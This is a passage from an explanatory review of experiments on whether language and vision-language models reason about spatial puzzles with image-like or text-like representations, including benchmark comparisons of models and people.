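Because many puzzles have more than one reasonable answer, McCarty and Morales had people grade the answers. Online raters saw McCarty and Morales's drawing of the finished figure with one of the answers, and judged how well the drawing represented that answer, from "not at all" (1) to "completely" (5). Someone who followed the instructions sensibly but pictured different proportions from those in the drawing could therefore lose points. McCarty and Morales also graded the answers themselves and combined the two sets of grades in a weighted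 average.

| Who or what answered | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL (Alibaba), a vision-language model | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba), a text-only model | 1.58 |

The human participants scored slightly below the middle of the scale on average, so the task was hard for them too. For some of the hardest puzzles, the whole group gave only one or two meaningful answers.

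### Did the models beat people?

The evidence that o3 did better than people is weak. The difference has a p-value of .0067, which doesn't meet the stricter threshold of .0028 that McCarty and Morales set because they made many comparisons. An earlier version of their paper reported p < .00001, but that test treated the five points available for each answer as five separate trials, which greatly exaggerated the amount of data. The safer conclusion is that o3 did about as well as the average person. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had larger leads over people, of 0.50 and 0.80 points.

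The human average also understates what people can do at their best. A paid volunteer who hears the instructions has to hold a half-built figure in memory and may not try very hard by the fifteenth puzzle. A model can refer back to the full instructions and write at length before it answers. *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, a conference abstract by McCarty and Morales (2026), reports that individual human answers often received higher ratings than the models' answers, even though the best models matched or exceeded the human average.

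According to the abstract, people and models also failed in radically different ways on a large proportion of the puzzles. The models tended to give the same answers, while people's answers varied more. This makes it less likely that the models solve the puzzles as people do, but it doesn't show which format either uses. Models trained on similar text could share mistakes because they share associations between descriptions and objects, whichever format they use to get from one to the other.

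One mistake described in the abstract is more informative about format. If the parts have the wrong proportions, a balloon with a string and a bow can look like a stick person. A solver who kept only a list of parts and connections, such as a circle above a line with something attached to the line, could not tell the two apart. A solver with a picture could make the same mistake by drawing the circle too small. One could distinguish these cases by stating the proportions in the instructions and checking whether the models' answers change as people's do.

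McCarty and Morales also asked their human participants how vivid their imagery was, using a standard questionnaire scored from 16 to 80. If the task depended on picturing things clearly, people with vivid imagery should have done better. The correlation between vividness and performance was −0.17, slightly opposite to that prediction and weak enough to be chance in a group of 100. The only person with the minimum score of 16, which means no visual imagery at all, ranked fifth. The seven people who scored 75 or more ranked from 18th to 94th.

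This is evidence against the claim that the puzzles require conscious images. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they require a pictorial format, because people with aphantasia may still have image-like representations that they do not experience. The participants also worked at home, where nobody could check whether they were sketching on paper.

### Generating an image at each step

If a task calls for pictures, a model that can make them should benefit from doing so. McCarty and Morales tested this by changing "imagine" to "generate an image" and giving o3 access to OpenAI's image generator. In one puzzle, o3 had to generate two capital B's, mirror the left one, overlay their straight strokes and add a small v on top to make a butterfly. At each step, o3 had the image generator edit the previous image.

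o3's mean rating fell from 3.13 to 2.77. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were weaker to begin with, also scored lower with images, but not significantly so. McCarty and Morales had conjectured that images would help. They did not try the image condition with GPT-5, because it had already failed with the other models.

If an image generator puts the v in the wrong place, the error carries over to every later step, so bad drawing may explain some of the loss. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since accurate renders barely helped GPT-5.2 in Hayashi and Hirata's rotation experiment. Either way, the result is poor evidence against internal imagery, because a person who pictures a butterfly clearly may still draw it badly, and might do worse if forced to work from the drawing.

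### Three explanations for the models' success

McCarty and Morales conclude that language, or at least something close to a propositional format, may be enough for tasks that psychologists thought required visual imagery. Their argument depends on the premises that the models solve the task and that they do so without pictures. The first premise is reasonably secure for the best models, but the second is much less so, and their three explanations differ on how it might fail.

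If the reasoning is propositional throughout and draws only on what the model learned from text, a sufficiently capable text-only model should be able to solve the puzzles, and image training should not matter much. Writing out more intermediate steps should help, because the model keeps track of the figure in those steps. GPT-5's fall to 2.04 at minimal effort fits this prediction. It would also fit a model that manipulates something pictorial, which might also need a written record of which letter comes next and where it goes.

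Models may reason propositionally but also use knowledge from image training, such as that umbrellas have domed tops and hooked handles. If so, image-trained models should beat comparable text-only models even on purely written puzzles, particularly when they have to name the finished figure. Their internal states would not need to be arranged like the figure.

The pictorial explanation predicts such an arrangement, but ratings of the final answers cannot show whether it exists. McCarty and Morales could not examine the internal workings of the best-performing models because the developers have not released the weights.

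Those developers have also not disclosed how they trained the models. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro accept images, so their training almost certainly included pictures. Only the instructions in the tests were limited to text, but McCarty and Morales called the systems themselves "text-only" in an earlier version of their paper. They also argued in that version that even image-trained models work with vectors that are "not visual in nature". That argument gives the propositional account little support, because the vectors are not sentences either.

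The best test of whether language alone is enough would use a model that had never been trained on images. McCarty and Morales tried several open-weight models, which anyone can download, including some text-only ones, but they did badly. The text-only Qwen 3 averaged 1.58, not far above the score for a completely wrong answer, and its vision-language relative, Qwen 3 VL, averaged 1.99. One would expect this difference if images supply useful knowledge, but both models scored too low for the comparison to be strong evidence. So the evidence that a model can solve these puzzles comes from models that probably learned from images.

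The Qwen models were also weaker in general, so this doesn't mean that image training is necessary. Other work doesn't settle whether it helps. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) found that image-trained models were no better than their text-only counterparts at counting shapes described as lists of line coordinates. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that some models rely on a direction in their internal states that image training introduced or strengthened, even when they reason about space from text. This doesn't show that they reason in an image-like format.

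Newer open-weight models might do better on the puzzles. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to write plans for images, such as a visual metaphor for an abstract idea, and had the plans compared for usefulness, expressiveness and novelty. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, came close behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, while small models with around 8 billion parameters did far worse. When the researchers turned a sample of the plans into images, people who saw only the images ranked the models in largely the same order, so the plans had visual content that did not depend on attractive prose. But inventing a scene is a different skill from tracking where a J joins a D, and Luo and colleagues say explicitly that they measure written plans, not mental imagery. The umbrella puzzles would be more revealing if someone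 gave them to a model as capable as these but trained only on text.

McCarty and Morales also consider whether the models might have spatial imagery without object imagery. Spatial imagery would be enough to rotate and attach the parts, but perhaps not to name the resulting object, since the brain-damaged patient L.H. kept his spatial imagery and still had trouble recalling shapes. A model with only spatial imagery would still need some way to recognize the arrangement as an umbrella, such as a verbal description.

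### Drawing in characters

Text can also be laid out to look like what it describes. Well before the umbrella experiment, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind's Eye of LLMs*, tried to get GPT-4 to reason this way. Their method, Visualization-of-Thought, added a single instruction: "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." GPT-4 drew small grids of letters, symbols and coloured square emoji, and redrew them as it went. To track a walk across a map, for example, it reprinted the map after each move with the current square marked.

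In two of the tasks, GPT-4 was given a map made of squares and had to plan a whole route in one and give the next step in the other. In another task, it chose which of two versions of a piece, such as an L or a T made of four squares, would help fill a rectangle. In the last, it was given a verbal description of a 3 × 3 grid with an object at each location, followed directions and named the object it reached. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

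| Task | Ordinary chain of thought | Told not to draw | Told to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the whole route | 9.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| Give the next step | 48.6 | 48.5 | 55.3 |
| Choose the piece that fits | 54.2 | 47.0 | 63.9 |
| Follow verbal directions | 54.0 | 35.5 | 59.0 |

Drawing helped on every task, though its gain over ordinary chain of thought was not statistically significant for verbal directions. On the choice between two pieces, ordinary chain of thought scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 often drew grids without being asked, which is why forbidding them lowered its scores so much on two of the tasks.

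The grids were usually wrong. The last one GPT-4 drew matched the true state only 26% of the time in the map tasks and 24% in the fitting task. When that grid was right, GPT-4 answered correctly 65% of the time in the map tasks and 77% in the fitting task. Its overall score in the fitting task was 63.9%, which implies that it still chose the right piece in about 60% of cases where the grid was wrong or missing. A correct grid seems to have helped, but GPT-4 was not simply reading its answers off the drawing. Wu and colleagues also found cases in which the words and the grid contradicted each other.

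Drawing did not help GPT-4 on a task that arithmetic could solve. On a ring of 12 locations, the model could reduce "15 steps clockwise, then 3 steps back" to (15 − 3) mod 12 = 0, the starting point. It scored 52.5% with ordinary reasoning and 49.5% when told to draw, a difference of six questions in 200. Weaker models generally gained less from drawing. Llama 3 70B improved on the map and direction tasks but not on fitting pieces, and GPT-3.5 got worse at choosing the next step.

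Wu and colleagues conjecture that GPT-4 learned to draw from the text diagrams that programmers put in code comments, which often show a data structure before and after an operation. When they told GPT-4 to use "ascii-art", the usual name for pictures made of typed characters, it drew more consistently and its score on verbal directions rose to 62.5%.

### Is a character grid a picture or a text?

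On the page, a character grid is a picture. Here is the L again, without spaces:

```
X..
X..
XX.
```

Squares that touch in the L also touch in the grid, but a language model receives the grid as a single line of tokens. If each character and each line break were one token, the X's would be at positions 1, 5, 9 and 10. Moving one square right would add one to the position, and moving one square down would add four. After the quarter turn, the X's would be at positions 7, 9, 10 and 11, and the rotation isn't obvious from the two lists of numbers.

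Moran's argument that a data structure cannot be separated from its operations applies here. If some of a model's attention heads reliably attend four positions back, they connect each square to the one above it, and the model can use the grid somewhat as we use a picture. If the model only recognises familiar strings of characters, it is using the grid as text. But real tokenisers merge neighbouring characters, so the square above may not be a fixed number of tokens away.

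One way to tell the difference is to change the drawing without changing what it shows. *From Building Blocks to Planning* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which models could recognise what some drawings made of text characters depicted, but remained far behind people when the drawings were shifted, rotated or had noise added. We would expect this from models that had mostly learned particular strings, whereas a person hardly notices when a drawing is moved three spaces to the right.

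More recent models read grids quite well but have trouble drawing them. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models statements about the relative positions of up to eight objects, such as one being to the upper left of another, and asked how two of the objects were related. GPT-4.1 scored 72.5% when turning grids into descriptions but 53.6% when turning descriptions into grids. The other models they tested also did worse at drawing. A model can describe a grid one pair of objects at a time, but to draw one it has to place all the objects so that every statement holds at once.

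Drawing a grid tended to lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered 85.8% of the questions correctly from the description alone and 83.8% when it drew its own grid before answering in the same response. When Huang and colleagues supplied a correct grid alongside the description, it scored 92.8%. This improvement does not show that the picture-like layout made the difference, because the supplied grid already combines the statements, which is the difficult part, and a list of correct coordinates might have helped just as much.

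These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, but a difference between the tasks may explain why. In the map and fitting tasks, where drawing produced clear gains, GPT-4 started with a correct grid in the prompt and only had to update it. Huang and colleagues' models had to construct the grid from sentences. GPT-4 had to do this only when following verbal directions, and its gain over ordinary reasoning on that task was not significant. Character grids may help a model keep track of a layout it already has, but lead to errors when it has to work out the layout itself.

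Huang and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen 3 on 4,000 examples of drawing grids from descriptions. Its accuracy on the written questions rose from 75.0% to 82.2%, although it no longer drew anything before answering. Training it only to read grids did not help, and its accuracy was 73.7%. Learning to draw also improved its results on three other sets of spatial problems that contained no grids.

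The trained model might be forming something like the grid in its internal states. But drawing practice also teaches a model to combine separate statements into one consistent arrangement. Johnson-Laird's mental models do this too, and a list of coordinates could as well. The grids are more like the layouts that mReasoner builds than like a picture of an umbrella.

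## The same spatial problem given as text and as a picture

Researchers compare text with real pictures, not just character grids, by testing one model on matched versions of a problem, such as the L as a list of coordinates and the L as a drawing. They can also add a version that contains both, although either alone would be enough to solve the problem.

A model might do worse with the drawing because it misreads it, for example by putting the foot at (1, 1). Researchers can check for this perception error by asking the model only to list the filled squares.

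A model that misapplies the rule (x, y) → (−y, x) should get both the text and picture versions wrong, which lowers both scores. Weak reasoning would produce a gap between the scores only if the model used a worse method for pictures than for text.

A model may also perceive the drawing well enough but fail to link it to the words of the question. It might register four squares in a corner but be unable to tell which row and column each one is in. The combined version helps detect this. The list already contains everything the model needs, so if adding the drawing lowers the score, missing information can't be the cause. Either the drawing distracted the model or the model failed to match it to the list.

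### Two early benchmarks

*Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpatialEval, a benchmark with matched text and picture versions of each question. The map task uses either a map of invented shops or sentences that give the direction from one shop to another. In the maze task, the model answers questions such as how many right turns there are in a route marked with coloured blocks or typed characters. In the grid task, it counts the rabbits in a 5 × 5 grid of animals or identifies the animal in a certain place. Another task pairs photographs with captions that average more than 1,000 words.

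From the images alone, most of the open-weight models did little better than guessing on the maps and mazes. The animal grid is more informative, because models could do it to some extent and Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the picture. These are the results for one small vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B:

| What the model received | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 73.1 |
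| Text and an image of random noise | 61.5 |
| Text and the matching picture | 58.8 |
| Picture alone | 47.1 |
| Text and a picture from another problem | 41.6 |

Adding the matching picture lowered the model's score by 14 points, and adding an image of meaningless noise lowered it by almost 12. Most of the loss therefore came from having any image in the prompt, and little came from misreading the animals. The picture's content still affected the model's answers, since a wrong picture lowered the score by a further 17 points. On the mazes, a wrong picture made almost no difference to any of the models. They scored between 22% and 39% with the right one, so the picture was probably helping them little.

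Wang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models rely less on pictures when the text is sufficient. But the grid results suggest that a picture can still make a model rely less on text that contains the answer. Larger commercial models showed the same preference for text. GPT-4V improved by 25.6 points on the grid when given the text as well as the picture, and GPT-4o reached 98.9% with both.

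Wang and colleagues suggest that these models translate a picture into the "language space" and reason there, and that the translation is worse than a description written for the task. This would explain the scores, but they could also be explained by an encoder that loses detail before any reasoning begins, whatever format the model reasons in.

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) presents SPACE, a benchmark of 15 tasks taken from psychology. All but one come in both image and text versions. The text versions use arrays of characters. For the navigation tasks, the researchers chose characters that each model's tokeniser would keep separate, so that neighbouring cells would not merge into one token.

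The table gives percentages for GPT-4o and for people on some of the smaller-scale tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o, image | GPT-4o, text | People, image | People, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find targets among distractors | 70.2 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Recall the order in which blocks lit up | 68.0 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Add two grids of dots | 40.5 | 93.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Judge directions from another viewpoint | 26.5 | 55.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
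| Mental rotation | 33.3 | 41.9 | 78.5 | 90.0 |

Guessing would score 25% on each of these. The largest gap is on adding grids, where a blue dot in only one grid gives a blue dot in the answer, blue dots in both give a white one, and red dots don't count. A model given characters can apply this rule cell by cell, but a model given images first has to find which cell each dot is in. People did equally well with characters and images.

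The image and text scores for mental rotation are not comparable, because the image version uses solid figures like those of Shepard and Metzler, while the text version uses flat patterns and a limited set of turns. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this text version and two others are much easier than the image versions. But these easier versions don't explain the overall gap between image and text scores. Across all the small-scale tasks, GPT-4o averaged 40.1% with images and 65.2% with text. On the six tasks whose versions match closely, its averages work out to 42.6% and 71.4%, a slightly wider gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averages on the same six tasks are 49.3% and 71.3%.

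SPACE also has navigation tasks, in which the model follows a walk through an environment and then judges directions and distances, picks out the right map, retraces the route or finds a shortcut. GPT-4o averaged 28.8 when the walk was shown as pictures of an overhead map and 32.6 when it was shown as arrays of characters. Random responses would average 15. GPT-4o did badly with both, so the small difference is weak evidence of which form suits it better. People found the arrays harder, picking the right map every time after watching the pictures but only two-thirds of the time after reading the characters.

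### Path puzzles

Models newer than GPT-4o have shown similar gaps. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on Spatial-Gym, a set of puzzles where the solver draws a line along the edges of a grid from a start to an end. The line must not cross itself, and symbols on the grid add further rules. For example, the line must pass through every dot and separate stones of different colours into different regions. The model chooses one move at a time from a list of legal moves and receives the updated grid as text.

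People solved 98% of the puzzles. The best model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16%. It reached the end of the grid in 85% of cases, so its main difficulty was following the rules. A line that satisfies them often has to take a detour. The correct lines get longer on harder puzzles, but the models' lines hardly lengthened.

Kaesberg and colleagues then tried a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B. It solved 10.2% of the puzzles from text, about the same as its text-only relative. When they added the pictures that human participants had used, it solved 2.8%, compared with 2.4% for choosing legal moves at random.

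They attribute the drop to the model's inability to connect the two inputs, and say it has particular trouble working out which row and column things are in. This is plausible, because the text was still in the prompt and had been enough for the model to solve some puzzles without a picture. But they did not repeat the test with a noise image or a picture of the wrong puzzle, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that any image might have lowered the score. The evidence also comes from one model that was failing nine puzzles in ten to begin with.

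### Filled squares

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, removed the reasoning and asked models only to copy a grid. Each of the 15 grids had 15 × 15 cells, with between 24 and 94 filled. In one version, a # marked each filled cell and a dot marked each empty one. In the other, filled cells were black squares and empty cells were white. Both versions were image files, so even the characters had to pass through the image encoder, unlike the character grids of Huang and colleagues, which reached the models as text tokens.

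Counting the cells a model gets right would be misleading here. On average about 60 of the 225 cells were filled, so a model could score 73% by copying every grid as empty. Levental therefore reports an F1 score for the filled cells, which combines two measures. Precision P is the share of the cells the model marked as filled that really were filled. Recall R is the share of the filled cells that the model marked. F1 is their harmonic mean:

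```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. An empty copy has a recall of zero, so its F1 is zero. For the squares, Claude's precision was 34.5% and its recall was 25.9%, which gives an F1 of 29.6%.

| Model | F1, characters (%) | F1, squares (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 53.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 | 34.1 |

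The scores for the squares are very low. Claude marked about 45 cells per grid, and marking 45 cells at random would give an F1 of about 23%. ChatGPT marked far too many cells in the fuller grids. Gemini did better than the other two on the five emptiest grids, averaging 68%, but covered the fuller ones with repeated L-shapes unrelated to the original.

Levental tested whether models lose count because large black areas have no visible divisions. Adding gridlines raised Claude's score only from 29.6% to 32.6%. A second control put a small "1" inside each black square and a "0" inside each white one. On the three grids used for this test, Claude's F1 rose from about 35% to 79.6%, and Gemini's from about 29% to 85.7%. Both models copied the emptiest grid perfectly. The squares were in the same positions as before, so the models could evidently locate a cell when it contained a character.

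ChatGPT scored only 51.1% with the labels, but it had scored about 39% on plain squares, so the labels seem to have helped a little. Levental instead says they interfered with its performance.

Levental proposes that the models read characters in an image much as text-recognition software does, which preserves the characters' order and therefore their positions, but keep only the approximate positions of other shapes. The label control supports this for Claude and Gemini. The explanation is still an inference from behaviour, based on one run per condition through the companies' websites, and for Gemini on the better of two runs. All three models now have successors.

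The experiment shows that much can go wrong before any spatial reasoning starts. An L made of black squares and an L made of X's have the same shape, but these models located the second much more easily. A low score on a picture problem may therefore be no evidence of how a model would have turned the figure. The experiment also complicates the contrast between pictures and text, since the models seem to have treated an image of characters largely as text.

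### Writing out the reasoning

A chain of thought about a picture repeats the task that Levental set, because the model has to put the picture's contents into words before it can use them in later steps. Writing out the reasoning often helps on text problems. In Spatial-Gym, the text-only Qwen 3 solved 10.6% of the puzzles with extended reasoning and 2.2% without it.

Asking models to reason step by step may make them less accurate on spatial problems given as pictures. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.7% to 59.7% overall, losing almost eight points on a set of questions about depth and distance but gaining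 almost two on a set about 3D relations. Of eight models that other groups had built by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason, only one beat the original model answering directly.

Kancheti and colleagues tested what the models were reasoning about by replacing each picture with a plain grey one and adding the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time when it answered directly and 43% when it reasoned first. One of the reasoning-trained models chose it less than 6% of the time. Another, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, described the cave entrance at the bottom of the blank image and gave coordinates for it.

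This shows that models can base their written reasoning on expectations about caves and trees when they have no visual evidence. It doesn't show that these expectations cause the errors when there is a real picture. It's also unclear whether the effect extends to stronger models. Reasoning lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 69.7% to 69.0% and raised GPT-4o's from 65.1% to 65.6%, differences too small to mean much.

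In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) looked for the point at which the reasoning goes wrong. The questions had two possible answers, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front, and the models wrote at most 512 tokens of reasoning. Zhang traced the errors to what the models wrote, after ruling out some simple explanations. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length, in a separate turn, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points in the eight open-weight models tested. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered less than a point, so the models had not simply forgotten it.

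Zhang then examined 3,014 cases in which a model was right when it answered directly and wrong when it reasoned first. In 57% of them, the last spatial relation in the reasoning was false, usually because the model had misdescribed which shape covered the other. In another 24%, the model wrote a true relation and then chose the wrong answer. This happened mostly when the question reversed the relation, for example when the model had written "the circle is in front of the square" and had to decide whether the square is behind the circle. In the rest, the reasoning stated no relation.

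Zhang tested how much the picture still mattered after a model had written out its reasoning, using pairs of images that differed only in which shape was in front. The model wrote its reasoning about one image. Zhang then removed the concluding sentence, kept the rest and swapped in the other image. A model that followed the picture would change its answer. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, swapping the images moved its answers by 62 points on a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture. When the prompt included its own reasoning, the swap moved them by 8 points. Mirrored photographs gave the same result for left and right, with the average effect across seven models falling from 70 points to 3.

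It is reasonable for a model to rely on its written reasoning, but that reasoning was often less accurate than the information in the model's internal states. In three of the models, Zhang trained a probe on the internal states at the word where the model stated a false relation. The probe recovered the true depth order with 88% to 93% accuracy, so the written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what a model represents about a scene. But the probe results don't show what format that information takes, and changing the states along the direction the probe found did not improve the models' answers. The information may have been present in a form that the model couldn't use at that point.

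Writing out their reasoning sometimes helped the models. When they answered directly, many relied on a crude rule that whatever is lower in the picture is closer. Reasoning weakened this reliance in all 13 open-weight models tested for it, which helped some of them when the rule was misleading. Correcting the first false claim also helped. When Zhang replaced a model's first statement about the shapes with a true one, five of six models scored 14 to 35 points higher than they had by answering directly. Written statements can evidently carry the information a model needs to answer such questions, provided they are accurate.

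The strongest commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, changed their answers when a new picture contradicted what they had written. Three others, which Zhang ran with their reasoning mode switched off, stuck to the text as the open-weight models did. Claude and GPT-6 Astra did some hidden reasoning before answering, and may have used it to check the picture again. Zhang's comparison can't separate the effect of this reasoning from that of other differences between the models.

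### Models and people on picture problems

*Perception Test 2026* (2026), a summary of an annual competition, reports that leading models still fall short of average people in perception, especially in spatial understanding, though this is no longer true on some tests.

*Blueprint-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, asked models to draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 55 existing benchmarks, some of them spatial. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed models four views of a room, one of which came from an altered copy, and asked which didn't belong. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI and the company Elorian, asked about things that people infer at a glance from images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between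 two parked ones.

| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plans from photographs (0 = random, 1 = perfect) | 0.586 | 0.586 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions (%) | 95.8 | 96.0 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions and across views (%) | 94.1 | 89.6 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Find the view that doesn't belong (%) | 83.3 | 39.7 (GPT-6 Astra Pro) |
| Physical and spatial questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (%) | 94.9 | 53.6 (GPT-6 Astra) |

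The tie on floor plans is recent. GPT-5.4, from earlier in 2026, scores 0.271. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) also tested GPT-5.4, which scored 61.0% on a set of spatial tasks where people scored 87.8%. Because GPT-5.4 predates the tie, that gap is a poor guide to current models.

The tie also needs some qualification, because Andon Labs tested people on only 12 of the 50 apartments, and neither people nor models came close to a perfect plan. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect to which, and most of the rest on the numbers of rooms and doors. Rotating or mirroring a plan doesn't lower its score. A model could therefore do well with a list of statements such as "the kitchen opens onto the hall", without representing the apartment's shape or dimensions accurately.

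Rasheed and colleagues found that models were weaker when they had to recover exact geometry. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six at reconstructing a 3D scene from several views, had 2.3 times the error of a program built for the task. People aren't good at exact measurement either. In *FlowBench* (2026), people correctly judged whether objects in real photographs were within a given distance of each other 71.3% of the time, compared with 85.6% for GPT-6 Astra. On simulated scenes, people did better than every model without special training.

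In Cao and colleagues' test, accuracy varied greatly with the kind of alteration. When two objects had changed places, GPT-6 Astra Pro found the altered view 92.1% of the time, close to people's 97.0%. Its accuracy fell to 27.2% when an object had moved, compared with 71.6% for people, and to 7.2% when an object had turned by 30 to 90 degrees, compared with 76.0% for people. Guessing would give 25%, but models could score lower because the test included views that looked different only due to the camera's position, and the models often chose those.

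A change of places is easy to put into words, for example "the lamp is now where the vase was." To notice that a chair has turned, a model has to work out how much of the difference between two pictures comes from the camera's movement. A model that reduces each view to a list of objects and rough positions would be expected to show this pattern, but so would a model that has picture-like states and cannot align two viewpoints. A text version of the benchmark might help tell these explanations apart, but there isn't one.

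In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the models' errors to perception, 41% to inferences about things not shown, and only 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. Most errors therefore seem to arise before the models reason from the facts. On questions about whether something would fit or was within reach, the most common error was misjudging size. People scored 93.1% across the whole benchmark, which also includes questions about social situations and abstract patterns. The top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon, has 55.4%.

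The way researchers choose questions makes some of these gaps larger. Guo and colleagues kept 522 of 3,466 draft questions, dropping any on which reviewers disagreed, which removes questions that people find hard or ambiguous. Cao and colleagues used the models' mistakes in trial runs to design the misleading views. The scores therefore describe selected weak spots, though neither choice is unfair, since people do solve these problems and the models don't. Rasheed and colleagues also favoured benchmarks on which leading models still had room to improve, but chose them to cover a broad range of visual tasks.

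Cao and colleagues also tried to close the gap on 100 of their questions. Accuracy started at 24%, and neither better prompts nor a 3D reconstruction of the room raised it to 50%. Supplying the true camera information raised it to 61%, though the explanation was sound in only 48% of cases. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out how the views related to one another.

Training also helped. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 21.9% of a separate set of questions before training, 33.3% after training on the correct answers, and 41.8% after training on those answers with written explanations. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning in words often harms small models on picture problems, because the explanations used in training were correct, while those that such models write themselves often misdescribe the picture.

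## What training on images changes when the input is text

Researchers can also compare a vision-language model with the text-only model it was built from, giving both only text. If models learn something like imagery from pictures, the vision-language model should do better on spatial questions.

### Vision-language models and their backbones

In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned scenes into detailed written descriptions with distances and angles, and tested models on 3,892 questions about them. The table gives average scores out of 100, with and without a reasoning mode in which the model writes a long chain of thought before answering. "B" stands for billions of parameters. Guessing would average about 27, and people averaged 74.

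| Pair | Text-only backbone | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 34.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 42.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B, reasoning mode | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 37.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B, reasoning mode | 45.0 | 45.7 |

The vision-language model did better than its backbone in every pair, but never by much. Reasoning mode made a bigger difference than image training, and it helped the backbones more. It added 7.1 points to the 8B backbone's score and 3.6 to the 8B vision-language model's, which left them almost level. On average, then, the backbone could close most of the gap by reasoning in writing.

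Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Without reasoning mode, more than half of the 8B vision-language model's advantage came from two of the 17 tasks: counting objects across overlapping views and noticing when an object in one view contradicted the others. On pure mental rotation, where one might expect imagery to matter most, both 8B models scored 24%, about chance. With reasoning mode on, the backbone scored 84% on 50 spatial puzzles such as LEGO assembly, compared with 58% for the vision-language model.

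*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also found that vision-language models generally beat their backbones, in this case on written questions about rotating one's viewpoint. But in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) found no clear pattern in four pairs of models. Their problems use coordinates, much like the L. A model might have to turn a path into instructions, work out where an object is from a viewer's position, or name the shape that a list of blocks makes.

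The vision-language model in the Mistral pair scored 87% on writing instructions with fixed directions, and the text-only model scored 59%. In the smaller Qwen pair, the text-only model did better, with 76% to the vision-language model's 44%. In the 32B Qwen pair, the vision-language model scored 12% on that task and the text-only model 58%, but on locating objects relative to a viewer, the vision-language model scored 68 out of 100 and the text-only model 34. In Spatial-Gym, the vision-language model did about as well with text input as its text-only counterpart.

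Sidhu and Hockenmaier's results are more consistent for naming shapes. The vision-language model scored higher on names in the Mistral pair (42 against 30) and in the 32B Qwen pair (55 against 43). McCarty and Morales's second explanation predicts this kind of advantage. In that explanation, a model reasons in propositions but has learned from images what things look like, which could help it recognize a stack of blocks as a column without enabling it to rotate the stack.

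None of these pairs isolates the effect of images. A vision-language model has usually had more training than its backbone, on text as well as pictures, so it may have improved for reasons unrelated to vision. Sidhu and Hockenmaier also had to use models that were only similar in size, comparing 7B with 12B and 8B with 11B. With only 100 questions per task, their scores can easily move by five points through chance. Guo and colleagues had a vision-language model write some of their descriptions and questions. They cite the Qwen2.5-VL report for that model, and models from the same family may be better at following those descriptions.

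Image training is not necessary for the grid problems. Sidhu and Hockenmaier trained Flan-T5, a text-only model with under a billion parameters, on 3,000 examples for each task. It then wrote correct instructions from a walker's changing point of view 95% of the time, compared with 17% for the 32B vision-language model, which was not trained on these examples. Gemini 3 Pro got all of these right without special training, but it also accepts images, so its success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

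### What probes find in text-only models

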